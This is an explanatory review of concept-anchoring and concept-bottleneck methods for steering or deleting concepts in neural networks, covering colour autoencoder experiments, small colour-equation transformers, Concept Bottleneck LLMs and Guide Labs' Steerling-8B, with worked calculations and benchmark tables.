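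These values are expectations that depend on the assumptions, although Fraser and Wielopolski call them theoretical bounds. Suppression gave red an error of 0.284 in the anchored model and 0.213 in the isolated one, so ¼ is neither an upper nor a lower bound. Ablation gave 0.343 in the isolated model, slightly above ⅓. The only firm bound comes from restricting the output channels to between 0 and 1, so the error can be at most 1, which happens if red decodes as cyan.

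Nothing in training determines which colour the decoder produces for a vector of zeros. In the anchored model, suppressed red comes out dark grey, and a grey with all channels at about 0.085 would give the measured error. In the isolated model, suppressed red must have kept a slight red tint, because its error is below 0.222, the lowest that any grey can have for pure red (at a brightness of ⅓). An error below that requires a red channel above the average of the other two.

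In the anchored model, red's error after ablation was 0.333333, but this match with ⅓ has a different cause. Decoding red as black also gives an error of exactly ⅓, because only the red channel is wrong, and ablated red visibly turned black in *Experiment 2.6*, an earlier run with a similar design. The match is therefore not evidence that the direction was random.

### Why damage should follow similarity

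Ideally, removing red should damage orange somewhat, yellow less and blue not at all. Fraser and Wielopolski argue that the error from suppression should grow with the square of a colour's similarity to red:

- Suppression moves a latent vector by exactly its component along the anchor, which is its cosine similarity to red.
- If the decoder is roughly linear, the rebuilt colour changes in proportion to this movement.
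- The error squares that change.
- If training has arranged the colours well, cosine similarity in the latent space matches the similarity of the colours themselves.

They say that the last step is an observation about trained networks, not a mathematical identity. To test the argument, they built a similarity score from hue, saturation and brightness. For bright, saturated colours, the score falls linearly from 1 at red to 0 for hues 90 degrees away on the colour wheel. Orange, 30 degrees from red, scores 0.67, and yellow, 60 degrees away, scores 0.33. Multiplying the squares of these scores by red's error of 0.284 predicts errors of 0.126 for orange and 0.032 for yellow. The measured errors were 0.154 and 0.046, so the pattern is about right, but the errors fall more slowly than predicted.

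Selectivity in these experiments is the R² of this relationship, the share of the variation in error between colours that a linear fit to squared similarity explains. An R² of 1 would mean that the errors fit the line exactly. R² doesn't measure whether red is gone, since errors a hundred times smaller in the same proportions would give the same score, so red's own error is also needed to judge that.

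Fraser and Wielopolski found that ablation errors fit the cube of similarity better than the square, and suggest that the division by length causes this. A short calculation supports their explanation. For a colour 60 degrees from red in the latent space, suppression moves the vector by 0.5, a squared distance of 0.25, or 25% of the value for red. Ablation turns red through 90 degrees, a squared distance of 2, and turns the other colour through 30 degrees, a squared distance of 0.27, or 13% of the value for red. Ablation damage should therefore fall off more steeply than suppression damage with distance from red, though this doesn't establish an exact cube.

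### Cyan at the other end of the axis

The table gives the increase in error for the model that Fraser and Wielopolski selected from each design. The figures come from *Experiment 2.4.1* and *Experiment 2.9.1*. The table omits lime and purple, whose errors rose by less than 0.0005 in every case.

| Colour | Anchored: suppression | Anchored: rotation | Anchored: ablation | Isolated: suppression | Isolated: ablation |
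|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.284 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.213 | 0.343 |
| Orange | 0.154 | 0.135 | 0.137 | 0.128 | 0.143 |
| Yellow | 0.046 | 0.030 | 0.031 | 0.036 | 0.024 |
| Teal | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.140 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Cyan | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.341 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Azure | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.153 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Magenta | 0.048 | 0.033 | 0.034 | 0.011 | 0.009 |
| Pink | 0.158 | 0.144 | 0.148 | 0.103 | 0.124 |
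| Light grey | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

In the anchored model, suppression and rotation damaged only red and its neighbours, with R² values of 0.99 and 0.98. Ablation damaged cyan as badly as red, with an R² of 0.37.

This happens because cyan is red's exact opposite once brightness is set aside. Subtracting the average of the three channels from red, (1, 0, 0), leaves (⅔, −⅓, −⅓). For cyan, (0, 1, 1), it leaves (−⅔, ⅓, ⅓). Putting the two colours at opposite ends of one axis saves a dimension, because no colour is both at once. Ablation spared lime, purple and the greys. The same subtraction leaves (0, ½, −½) for lime and (0, −½, ½) for purple, both perpendicular to red, and it leaves zero for greys.

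Suppression spares cyan because it acts only on vectors within 90 degrees of red. Without this limit, the formula would move cyan from (−1, 0, 0, 0) to the zero vector, as it does red. Ablation, which sets weights to zero, can't be limited this way because a zero weight removes positive and negative entries alike. In the anchored model, suppression's advantage over ablation therefore depends on acting on only one side of the axis.

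*Experiment 2.6* aimed to delete "warmth", an axis with red at one end and cyan at the other, so damage to both colours was intended. As predicted in the notebook, error was high for red and cyan and low for lime, white and black.

### Making the axis safe to delete

In *Experiment 2.8*, a repulsion term meant to protect cyan pushed every colour away from (−1, 0, 0, 0) in a four-dimensional model. This cleared the space opposite red, but it also left many pinks, greys and greens with positive first entries. Deleting the axis then damaged many other colours as well as red. The largest error was 0.74, more than twice the expected ⅓, and the median was 0.044, compared with 0.003 in *Experiment 2.6*. Most greys came out much too bright, and the saturated colours became washed-out greens and blues.

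The larger isolated model, which had a second repulsion term, avoided this problem. Ablation raised red's error by 0.343 and left cyan unharmed, with an R² of 0.98. Suppression remained selective, again with an R² of 0.98, but removed red less thoroughly than in the anchored model.

Orange and pink lost accuracy in every case. This is correct under the definition of selectivity, because both contain a lot of red. A designer who wanted to delete red and keep orange would need a different method or suppression with a high threshold, because ablation has no threshold to adjust.

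### A single anchor, and a whole plane

The anchored model also used labels for "vibrant" colours, which arranged the hues in a wheel. To check whether these labels mattered, Fraser and Wielopolski trained a four-dimensional model with the red anchor as its only concept term. *Experiment 2.5.1*, the notebook for this run, predicts that the interventions will be at least as precise as before. Suppression raised red's error by 0.23 and left the other listed colours unharmed. Ablation raised red's error by 0.33 and cyan's by 0.25. Cyan therefore moves to the opposite side of red's axis even when no label pulls the hues towards a plane.

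Another run drew the vibrant colours to the first two axes without anchoring red, then deleted both axes. This removed hue as a whole. Every saturated colour lost accuracy, while black, white and the greys were largely unaffected, even though no repulsion term had kept them out of the plane. The problem with cyan doesn't arise here, because the colours on opposite sides of the plane all belong to the concept being deleted.

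Red, green and blue became darker in this run, while yellow, cyan and magenta became brighter. Fraser and Wielopolski explain that a colour without hue collapses towards the line of greys between black and white. The nearest grey to red, (1, 0, 0), has a brightness of ⅓, and the nearest to yellow, (1, 1, 0), has a brightness of ⅔. Replacing either colour with its nearest grey would give an error of 0.22, which fits the finding that all the saturated colours had similar errors.

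### Sixty runs of each design

The figures in the table come from the best run of each design. Fraser and Wielopolski trained each design 60 times from different random starts. They discarded every run that another run beat on selectivity, reconstruction and placement together, which left four anchored and 22 isolated runs. They then chose the most selective remaining run of each design, which was also the most selective of all 60.

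| R² over 60 runs | Mean and standard deviation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression, anchored design | 0.95 ± 0.02 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Ablation, isolated design | 0.86 ± 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.98 |

A developer who trains a single anchored model can therefore expect suppression to work almost as well as in the table. The result of ablation varies much more between runs, and in the worst run the damage was almost unrelated to similarity to red. A developer could detect such a failure by testing the finished network, but training dozens of networks and keeping the best is practical only for very small ones.

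Fraser and Wielopolski attribute the variation to the division by length. When ablation removes a vector's first entry, the division stretches the remainder back to length one. The stretch is small for colours far from red, a factor of 1.15 at 60 degrees, but the factor is 19 at 3 degrees, the average angle between red and its anchor in the isolated model.

Ablation sends two almost identical reds, at (0.9987, 0.05, 0, 0, 0) and (0.9987, −0.05, 0, 0, 0), to opposite sides of the sphere, at (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, −1, 0, 0, 0). The small remainders left after removing the first coordinate hardly affected the output of the intact network, so training did little to constrain their directions. Accurate anchoring makes the problem worse, because the closer red is to its anchor, the more rescaling to unit length magnifies the remainder.

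Suppression has no such step, but the colour that replaces red still depends on the decoder's biases. Fraser and Wielopolski want explicit control over what the network falls back on for both interventions. For ablation, they suggest optimal ablation, an existing technique that replaces the removed component with a constant chosen by optimisation.

### Can geometry predict the side effects?

*Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts*, a post summarising the paper, describes the method as one of the few in which geometry limits the side effects of ablation in advance, so they don't have to be discovered by testing. In *SCA2*, the code repository for the project's next stage, z0u goes further and calls it the only training-time method of localising concepts with this property.

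If a colour's first latent entry is zero, neither suppression nor ablation changes its vector, so the output stays the same with any decoder. For any other colour, the first entry determines exactly how far the intervention moves the vector, so a developer can calculate these distances for test inputs without running the intervention.

Calculating a limit on the error from a distance also requires K, the fastest rate at which the decoder's output can change as its input moves. If K is 2 and a colour's component along the anchor is 0.1, suppression changes the rebuilt colour by at most 0.2. For a colour that the network had rebuilt perfectly, the error is then at most 0.2² / 3, or about 0.013. Fraser and Wielopolski do not calculate K. They assume instead that the decoder is approximately linear over short distances, but suppression moves red all the way from the surface of the sphere to its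 centre. The high R² values show that the assumption worked well enough in this small network, but they don't provide a limit that would hold in another one.

The property is also less special than *SCA2* suggests. Subtracting a component along any known direction moves each vector by exactly that component, whether the direction comes from an anchor or from a post-hoc search. Dropping the gender coordinate from GN-GloVe does the same. Anchoring with repulsion adds a training process that makes the components of unrelated inputs small. In the selected isolated model, no colour outside red's neighbourhood had an increase of more than 0.0025.

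Predictions based on latent geometry were most reliable for identifying which colours an intervention would harm. They correctly identified red and cyan in *Experiment 2.6*. Before the deletion in *Experiment 2.8*, a plot of the latent space showed the pinks, greys and greens on red's side of the axis, and it was noted in the notebook that this might cause trouble. Predictions of what would replace red were much less reliable. Colours nearly perpendicular to red's axis hardly move under ablation, so their errors should stay small, but where red itself ends up depends on the tiny component left after ablation.

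### What the removal leaves behind

A large error for red shows that the existing decoder can no longer rebuild it. It doesn't show that the information is gone, and in the case of suppression none of it is. Latent vectors start with length one, so the length of a suppressed vector reveals how much suppression took away:

z = z′ + √(1 − |z′|²) · v.

For the orange vector (0, 0.8, 0, 0), the missing component is √(1 − 0.64) = 0.6, which restores (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) exactly. The decoder fails only because it never learned to use the vector's length. A new decoder trained on suppressed vectors could learn to rebuild every shade of red. Rotating vectors to a fixed angle from red removes more information, because vectors that started 20 and 70 degrees from red can end at the same point.

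Ablation also hides each vector's length, because the network then divides the vector by it. But someone with access to the weights can inspect the vectors before this division. If the encoder used to produce (5, 0.1, 0, 0, 0) for a red input, it now produces (0, 0.1, 0, 0, 0), while the vectors for inputs unrelated to red keep their usual length. Fraser and Wielopolski point out that unusually short vectors could reveal which inputs the deleted concept covered, and that the tidy geometry might help an attacker. They leave open whether this would allow a practical attack.

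Ablation also leaves a trace in the weights, a row of zeros. A developer can avoid this by pruning the dimension from the network instead, which gave the same errors as ablation for every colour in *Experiment 2.9.1*. Fraser and Wielopolski still expect the deleted concept to have left a detectable imprint on the other dimensions, because those dimensions formed around it during training. *Experiment 2.6* also gives resistance to fine-tuning as a reason for deleting concepts from open models, but it doesn't measure the errors of an ablated network after further training.

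## Anchoring a concept in a small transformer

The colour autoencoder passed all its information about a colour through one small layer, but a transformer has no such bottleneck. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector at each token's position, called the residual stream, which each layer updates. Attention also copies information from earlier tokens to later ones.

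A concept can turn up in many places in a transformer. The equation "red + blue = purple" has five tokens, so a transformer with four layers computes 25 vectors for it, counting the initial embeddings. The vector at one position after one layer is called a state. *Efficient Representations are Controllable Representations* (2026) counts 64 states for each token in Phi-3-Mini, a language model with 32 layers, because it includes the state halfway through each layer.

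The designer has to choose the layers and positions at which to pull a concept towards its anchor. Labels on real text are little help in choosing positions, because a label such as "this paragraph contains a lie" doesn't identify the words that carry the lie. Fraser and Wielopolski suggested starting with a weak pull on every token of a labelled passage, hoping that the method's tolerance of noisy labels would make this sufficient.

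### A language of colour equations

Fraser began testing the method in transformers in July 2026 and reports on the work on the project's Manifund funding page, *Concept control in transformers with Sparse Concept Anchoring*. The model predicts the answers to equations such as "red + blue =". Each colour is a single token, and the model receives no information about what the colours look like.

Fraser tried vocabularies of 27, 64, 216 and 4,096 colours and chose 216, which gives six levels each of red, green and blue. With this vocabulary, the model gave almost perfect answers for pairs of colours it had not seen together in training.

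The model has four layers and 64-dimensional states of length one. It is a simplified version of the design in *nGPT* (2024), in which each layer moves the state part of the way towards a vector computed by attention, then part of the way towards one computed by the feed-forward network. For example, with a step size of 0.2, a state at (1, 0) moves towards a computed vector of (0, 1) by going to (0.8, 0.2), which is then scaled back to length one, giving (0.97, 0.24). If the steps are this small, a component along the anchor direction at the embedding can persist through several layers without any of them adding it again.

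### What linear probes found without an anchor

Fraser first looked at where an ordinary model puts the colours. He fitted a linear probe to predict the amounts of red, green and blue from the token embeddings of 215 colours, tested it on the remaining colour, and repeated this for every colour. The predictions formed a recognisable colour cube, so the model had learned the relations between colours from the equations alone.

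The cube did not line up with the axes, and all the states were roughly perpendicular to every axis, as we would expect of random directions. The squares of a unit vector's 64 entries add up to 1, so the average square is 1/64 and a typical entry is about 1/8 in magnitude. Each entry is the cosine of the angle between the vector and one axis, so a typical angle is about 83 degrees. About one random direction in twenty has a cosine greater than 0.25 in magnitude with a given axis.

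The choice of axes may matter somewhat more in larger transformers. Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* reports that individual coordinates have special significance in practice. It rules out layer normalisation and rounding errors as causes and tentatively attributes the effect to the Adam optimiser. The original nGPT design also learns a separate step size for each coordinate, which breaks the exact rotation symmetry unless all the step sizes are equal. Neither effect seems to have aligned red with an axis in Fraser's models.

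In another experiment without anchors, Fraser trained a model on both colour names and hexadecimal codes such as "#f00", but never in the same equation. The model learned both tasks well, but represented the two vocabularies differently. The representations stayed separate even when some equations mixed names and codes. In a language model, an anchor trained on labels for one way of expressing a concept may therefore miss another.

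### Pulling on a whole equation

Each label applies to a whole equation, and in most of the experiments it depends on the first operand. An equation that starts with pure red is labelled "red" 8% of the time, and one that starts with a similar colour is labelled less often. About 0.12% of training lines are labelled. Pure red accounts for 31% of these and the ten reddest colours for 85%. Applying the autoencoder's label formula to the first operand reproduces all three figures, so the errors in these labels are as mild as those in the earlier ones. The labels are less precise about where the concept appears, because every labelled line also contains another colour and the symbols "+" and "=".

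Fraser ran six experiments with anchors and set the method and predictions for each beforehand. Several predictions failed. The first experiment used only the attraction term, averaged over all states in the labelled lines. Red moved towards the anchor at (1, 0, …, 0), but the other colours moved with it.

The second operands probably contributed to this. A labelled "red + blue = purple" pulls "blue" towards the anchor as strongly as it pulls "red", and "blue" has the same embedding wherever it appears. The task loss does little to prevent this. If every colour had a component of 0.5 along the first axis, the other 63 entries would still have a combined length of 0.87, enough to tell the colours apart.

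In the second experiment, Fraser added the anti-subspace term from the autoencoder, which penalises the square of every state's first entry. This restored much of the separation between red and the other colours. Restricting the attraction to the first operand worked better, and combining the two gave some further improvement. However, a developer working with ordinary text would not know which token to restrict the attraction to.

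The uniform pull on every token placed the concept, but whenever the first operand was red, the states at all the other positions also pointed towards the anchor, even for tokens unrelated to red.

### Concentrating the pull with mellowmax

Fraser's solution was to replace the average over an equation's positions with a soft minimum, so that the states already closest to the anchor get most of the pull. The formula is called mellowmax and comes from *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning* (2016):

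mm(x) = (1/ω) · log[(1/n) · (e^(ωx₁) + … + e^(ωxₙ))].

Here x₁ to xₙ are the penalties at the n positions. A positive ω gives a soft maximum and a negative ω a soft minimum. As ω approaches zero, the result approaches the ordinary average.

Suppose the states for "red", "+", "blue" and "=" have cosine similarities to the anchor of 0.6, 0.1, 0 and 0.2. Their penalties, one minus the similarity, are 0.4, 0.9, 1 and 0.8. Each position's share of the pull is its term e^(ωx) divided by the sum of all four terms.

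| Position | Penalty | Share with plain average | Share with ω = −2 | Share with ω = −10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "red" | 0.4 | 25% | 47% | 97% |
| "+" | 0.9 | 25% | 17% | 0.7% |
| "blue" | 1.0 | 25% | 14% | 0.2% |
| "=" | 0.8 | 25% | 21% | 1.8% |

The pooled penalty is 0.775 with the plain average, 0.718 with ω = −2 and 0.536 with ω = −10.

This rule favours whichever state is ahead, so it could in principle settle on the wrong token, such as "+", which also occurs in every labelled line. But the repulsion also acts on unlabelled lines, which make up 99.88% of the lines that contain "+" and 92% of those that start with pure red. Relative to the repulsion, red as a first operand is therefore attracted far more often than "+", which probably explains why the pull settles on red.

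In the experiment, the pull concentrated on the first operand at the embedding layer, although Fraser had not specified that position. Fraser then let either operand trigger the label. The pull concentrated on the red operand in each line, and red was as distinct from the other colours as when Fraser specified the position. This is the most encouraging result for ordinary text, although a paragraph has hundreds of possible positions, compared with only a few in an equation.

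Of the pooling settings Fraser tried, only the softest gave a smooth gradation from red to unrelated colours in every run. It is unclear whether the first operand is the best place for the anchor in deeper layers. The model gives its answer at "=", so information about the operands has to reach that position by the last layer.

The final experiment showed that the attraction could have a constant weight and training could be half as long, but the repulsion still needed a schedule. A constant repulsion with the same total strength over the run lost the gradation between colours. An earlier experiment had shown that keeping the repulsion high for longer stopped the other colours from drifting. Fewer schedules would make the method easier to use in a large model, where each trial run takes a lot of compute.

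### Accuracy, and how red orange should be

All the anchored models had an accuracy (the share of answers that were exactly right) within 0.02 of the unanchored baseline. Fraser looked for the penalty strength at which accuracy starts to fall, and reports that the main experiments used penalties well below it. Linear probes recovered the colour cube about as well as they did without anchoring, although this comparison was noisy.

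With pooling and repulsion, colours unrelated to red were about as close to perpendicular to the anchor as in the unanchored models. The right position for orange or pink is less clear. Fraser scored the models against a target based on the steering results from the autoencoder, but the measured curve looked more like a sigmoid, which is flat at both ends and steep in the middle.

The shape matters because the damage from suppression should grow roughly with the square of a colour's component along the anchor. On the earlier scale of similarity to red, orange scores 0.67 and yellow 0.33. If the component equals the score, suppression should do 45% as much damage to orange as to red, and 11% as much to yellow. A sigmoid centred on 0.5 with a steepness of 10 would turn the scores into components of 0.85 and 0.15, so the damage would be about 72% for orange and 2% for yellow. The sigmoid makes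 a sharper boundary, but it puts orange on the same side as red. Fraser left the question open, reasoning that steering the model well matters more.

### How many concepts could have anchors?

A 64-dimensional space can have at most 64 mutually perpendicular directions. Reserving one for red uses 1.6% of them, and reserving eight would use 12.5%. Fraser argues that the near-perpendicular states in the unanchored model leave room for a couple of anchors wherever the designer wants them, but that anchoring every concept would leave none for superposition.

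The typical cosine of 0.125 supports the first half of this argument. A random direction is unlikely to coincide with something the model already represents, so the first anchor should conflict little with existing representations. But this figure is for a single pair of directions, and small overlaps add up. Suppose a state is the sum of a concept's unit vector and 16 other unit vectors in random directions. Along the concept's direction, the concept contributes 1 and the others contribute about √16 × 0.125 = 0.5, with a random sign. With 64 others, the interference is typically as large as the signal. Scaling the state to unit length shrinks the signal and the interference by the same factor.

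Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that a transformer's features would have to share a low-dimensional residual stream even if researchers knew every feature perfectly. This sharing can create interference weights, which link components in ways that are useless or harmful to the model's behaviour. A direction that looks unused because no feature points straight along it may still carry small parts of many features.

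The colour task also needs little of the latent space, since three numbers specify a colour and the model's states have 64 dimensions. The model's unchanged accuracy is good evidence that one anchor is harmless here, but a language model has to store far more concepts than it has dimensions. Finding out how many anchors a model can take would require adding them one at a time and checking both accuracy and placement. So far, Fraser has anchored only one concept per transformer.

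States that carry several anchored concepts would need special attention, because a unit vector equally close to four perpendicular anchors has a cosine of at most 0.5 with each. In the colour equations, two anchored operands could be at different positions, but a single word in ordinary text can carry several concepts.

### What Fraser has run

By November 2026, Fraser had reported no intervention on an anchored transformer.

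| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Anchoring red in the colour transformer | Done |
| Suppressing red or ablating its weights there | Planned |
| Anchoring an operation, such as a way of mixing colours | Planned |
| Blocking answers while the model can still check them | Planned |
| Anchors in a small natural-language model | Planned |
| Anchors in an existing open-weight language model | Planned |

Fraser trained small versions of the simplified nGPT on natural language, but without anchors and only to choose an architecture. The only new result on interventions is from the five-dimensional autoencoder, where the effect of deleting red had varied widely between runs. According to Fraser's first progress report on Manifund, choosing a target in advance for the deleted concept solved that problem.

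For the transformer, Fraser expects that removing the anchored direction will reduce accuracy to near chance on equations with red without reducing it on the others. The placement results don't show whether this will happen, because if a red state has a cosine of 0.8 with the anchor, the rest of the vector still has a length of 0.6, and later layers could use it to detect red. Fitting the colour probe again after removing the first axis would test for this leakage. Information about red could also have moved to another position before the intervention.

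According to the project, the method's main advantage is that its side effects can be predicted from geometry. This will also be harder in a transformer, because every later layer can amplify a change, whereas in the autoencoder the limit on the damage depended on how much the decoder could amplify it. If each of four layers can double a change, removing a component of 0.1 at the embedding could move the final state by as much as 1.6. Two unit vectors are never more than 2 apart, so a limit of 1.6 would be almost useless. The actual effect may be far smaller, but Fraser would have to measure it.

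Fraser wants to know whether suppression can stop the model from completing equations with red but leave it able to judge them. The test adds statements such as "red + blue = purple" for the model to mark as true or false. A model that can judge these equations but not complete them stands in for a language model that recognises a harmful behaviour but can't produce it. This may not work if both tasks use the same direction for red.

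Jesse Hoogland, who heads the research organisation Timaeus and recommended the project for funding, worries that it will reach small language models too late and move to large ones too soon. Fraser replies that a failure in a toy setting would count against the method itself, whereas a failure in a language model could have many other causes. z0u's project repository gives the same reason and lists sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) as the leading candidate for a later safety test. The first small language model is to use simpler concepts, such as sentiment and formality.

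The toy setting makes one part of the problem too easy. When red is a single token, the network can satisfy much of the anchor penalty by moving one entry in its embedding table. Fraser noted of the experiments without anchors that a language with one token per concept is not a good test of a transformer, and trained another model on colours spelled with several tokens. Anchoring red in that model would be closer to anchoring a concept such as deception, which a network has to infer from many words.

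The need for unit-length states should be less of an obstacle to larger models. *Training nGPT* (Loshchilov and Ginsburg, 2026) presents a training recipe for models with such states and tests it on modern models that combine transformer layers with Mamba-2, another sequence architecture.

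## Named concept units in large language models

Fraser's transformers have 64-dimensional states and an anchor for a single colour. In language models with billions of parameters, researchers have mainly used a different design, the concept bottleneck. This is a layer, usually near the output, in which each unit represents one named concept. Unit 1 might represent "sport" and unit 2 "business", and the model has to make its prediction from the units' values. Koh and colleagues introduced the design for classifiers in 2020. In the leakage tests on simple images described earlier, concept bottleneck models did better than concept whitening.

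Training combines two losses. The concept loss compares each unit with a label for its concept, and the task loss compares the final prediction with the right answer. A linear layer usually follows the units, so each word's score is a weighted sum of their values. If the "sport" unit has a value of 0.9 and a weight of 2 for the word "goal", it adds 1.8 to that word's score.

### Text classifiers with hundreds of named units

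Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) began with text classifiers in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*. They used ChatGPT to list concepts for each class, which gave 208 to 476 concepts per dataset. They then used a sentence-embedding model to score how close each text was to each concept, and trained the concept units to match these scores. The classifiers were one to five percentage points less accurate than ordinary fine-tuned models.

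Correcting the scores closed most of this gap. Sun and colleagues set a concept's score to zero whenever the text belonged to a different class from the one for which ChatGPT had listed that concept. On Yelp reviews, accuracy rose from 93.1% to 98.1%, compared with 97.8% for the ordinary model.

The correction removes some mistakes, but it also makes the concept labels depend on the class label. If "overpriced" is on the list for negative reviews, a positive review that complains about the price gets a target of zero for "overpriced". The unit then learns something closer to "overpriced, in a review that is negative overall".

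The results of deleting this unit fit that reading. The deletion changed the classification of 2,726 test reviews from negative to positive, and a separate language model judged that 79% of them clearly described something as overpriced. The other 564 may include the judge's mistakes, but we would also expect such cases if the unit carried general negativity. Human raters still found the units' names reasonable, giving an average of 4.12 out of 5 when asked whether the texts that most activated a unit matched its name.

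### Keeping named concepts out of the free units

A model that writes text needs far more information than a short list of concepts can hold. Sun and colleagues therefore gave Llama3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, two parallel layers near the output. One had named units, the other had free, unlabelled units, and the final layer took both as input. The named concepts were the datasets' own classes, which ranged from two kinds of sentiment to 14 categories of encyclopedia entry.

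The free units create an escape route. If they also carry "sport", the final layer can ignore the "sport" unit, and changing that unit will have little effect on the text. To prevent this, Sun and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict the concept from the free units, while training the free units to make the classifier's probabilities equal. The loss for the free units is

L = Σ pₖ log pₖ,

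where pₖ is the probability that the classifier gives to concept k. With four concepts and probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the loss is −0.94. With four equal probabilities it reaches its minimum, −1.39.

This adversarial loss serves the same purpose as a repulsion term. GN-GloVe's repulsion term penalised a single gender direction, whereas the classifier here keeps learning and can find new directions as the old ones become useless. The classifier is linear, so it can't find nonlinear traces. That matters less than usual because the final layer is also linear, but nonlinear traces could still affect predictions for individual texts.

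To test steering, Sun and colleagues set one named unit to 100 and the others to zero, then generated text without a prompt. They used another classifier to check whether the text belonged to the chosen class, and measured fluency by perplexity under the original Llama3-8B. A perplexity of 13 corresponds to choosing among 13 equally likely tokens at every step, so lower values usually mean more fluent text.

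| Measure | Film reviews (2 classes) | Yelp reviews (2) | News (4) | Encyclopedia entries (14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering success, with adversarial loss (%) | 82 | 95 | 85 | 76 |
| Steering success, without it (%) | 57 | 69 | 52 | 21 |
| Success expected by chance (%) | 50 | 50 | 25 | 7 |
| Perplexity, with adversarial loss | 116.2 | 13.0 | 18.3 | 37.6 |
| Perplexity, without it | 59.2 | 12.4 | 17.9 | 35.1 |
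| Perplexity, ordinary fine-tuned model | 84.7 | 6.6 | 12.5 | 41.5 |

The adversarial loss greatly improved steering on every dataset. Sun and colleagues describe steering without it as close to random. That is fair for film reviews, but in the last two columns steering succeeded at two to three times the chance level.

Perplexity on Yelp reviews nearly doubled, from 6.6 for the ordinary model to 13.0, though they call the two models' perplexities similar because broken text can reach about 500. Most of the increase on Yelp also occurred without the adversarial loss, so it must come from the bottleneck or other parts of its training. On film reviews, by contrast, the adversarial loss nearly doubled perplexity. None of these figures measures knowledge or reasoning.

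Classifying text by its most active named unit came within one percentage point of the accuracy of a Llama3-8B fine-tuned for classification. In a chatbot with four named units, two for detecting harmful requests and two for steering the answer, detection was 99.96% accurate and steering succeeded 91% of the time.

### Steerling-8B and its 33,732 named concepts

The company Guide Labs built a far larger concept layer into Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters. The layer has 33,732 named concepts and 101,196 free ones. The company's paper, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describes training the model from scratch on 1.35 trillion tokens.

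No existing list of concepts was large enough, so Guide Labs made one. A language model tagged 44 million passages, producing about 14 million different short tags. Clustering, filtering and merging reduced these to the named concepts, and a smaller annotation model then labelled the whole training text. The concepts include topics such as "investing and capital markets" and features of style such as tone.

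The labels apply to passages of roughly 150 to 256 tokens and don't identify the words that express the concept. Guide Labs handles this by calculating the probability that a concept occurs at least once in the passage:

1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂) … (1 − kₙ),

where kₜ is the unit's reading, between 0 and 1, at token t. Readings of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2 give 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.64. A high reading at one token is enough to satisfy the label, so the network can choose the position. Fraser used a soft minimum over positions for the same purpose.

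Each concept also has a learned vector of 4,096 numbers. The model multiplies each concept's vector by its reading and adds the results, which splits the final latent vector h into

h = named part + free part + residual.

The designer chooses which unit stands for "sport", but training determines the direction of that unit's vector in the latent space. With an anchor, the designer chooses the direction as well.

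### How much of a prediction the concepts explain

The residual is whatever the named and free concepts fail to reproduce. In the finished model, the three parts always add up to h, so the output layer receives the same vector as it would without the split. Only training limits how much information bypasses the concept bottleneck through the residual. One loss trains the free concepts to reproduce what the named ones leave out, and training also drops the residual at random so that the model learns not to depend on it.

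Guide Labs reports that 87.6% of the contributions to word scores come from concepts and the rest from the residual. This figure combines named and free concepts, so the named share could be much smaller. The measure also adds up the sizes of the contributions and ignores their signs. If the named concepts add 5 to a word's score, the free concepts subtract 4 and the residual adds 1, then concepts account for 90% of the total by this measure, although the residual supplies half of the final score of 2.

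Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), states that removing the residual from the trained model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. But the residual was evidently needed during training. When Guide Labs trained a smaller model without one, its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, levelled off at about 31%, compared with 36% for the same model with a residual.

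The split of each score is exact but not unique. With about 135,000 concept vectors in 4,096 dimensions, many combinations of readings produce the same sum. For example, three vectors of equal length 120 degrees apart add up to zero, so readings of (0.4, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.5, 0.5) give the same latent vector and the same prediction, but assign different contributions to each concept. That many vectors in 4,096 dimensions must overlap, although Guide Labs argues that separate vectors for each concept avoid superposition.

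### Comparison with ordinary models

| Model | HellaSwag | MMLU (exam questions) | GSM8K (school maths) | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 70.3 | 46.4 | 44.4 | 51.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 76.0 | 45.9 | 13.1 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 75.4 | 48.2 | 17.4 | 49.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 81.2 | 64.3 | 46.4 | 60.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 79.1 | 65.4 | 48.7 | 60.0 |
| LLaDA 8B | 70.5 | 65.9 | 70.3 | 61.8 |
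| OLMo 2 7B | 83.8 | 63.7 | 67.5 | 67.3 |

Steerling-8B scored about 10% below the average of the other six models, which used between 2 and 16 times as much computation. Its lead over Llama 2 and DeepSeek comes largely from mathematics, which Guide Labs emphasised in a final stage of training. The table can't show how much the concept layer lowers performance, because the models also differ in data and design. Steerling-8B, like LLaDA, is a diffusion model. It fills in masked tokens within a block instead of always writing from left to right.

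For a cleaner comparison, Guide Labs trained smaller models with and without the layer, and concluded that the layer imposes a small penalty that stays fixed with scale. The evidence is weaker than this wording suggests, because the largest of these runs used about 1/250 of the computation that went into Steerling-8B, so the conclusion depends on extrapolation. For ordinary left-to-right models, extending the fitted curves to unlimited training gives a loss of 1.19 with the layer and 1.86 without it, though a concept layer has no obvious way to make text that much more predictable.

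The smallest models probably distort the curves, because the full list of concepts took up about 89% of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model but only 4% in Steerling-8B. This falling share is a good reason to expect the concept layer to reduce performance only modestly in large models. Measuring the reduction would require training an eight-billion-parameter model without the layer on the same data.

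### Steering needed its own training

Guide Labs expected that adding a concept's vector to the latent states would bring the concept into the text, because the model already uses that vector. This worked poorly at the end of the main training run, and about a third of the tested concepts never became active at any strength.

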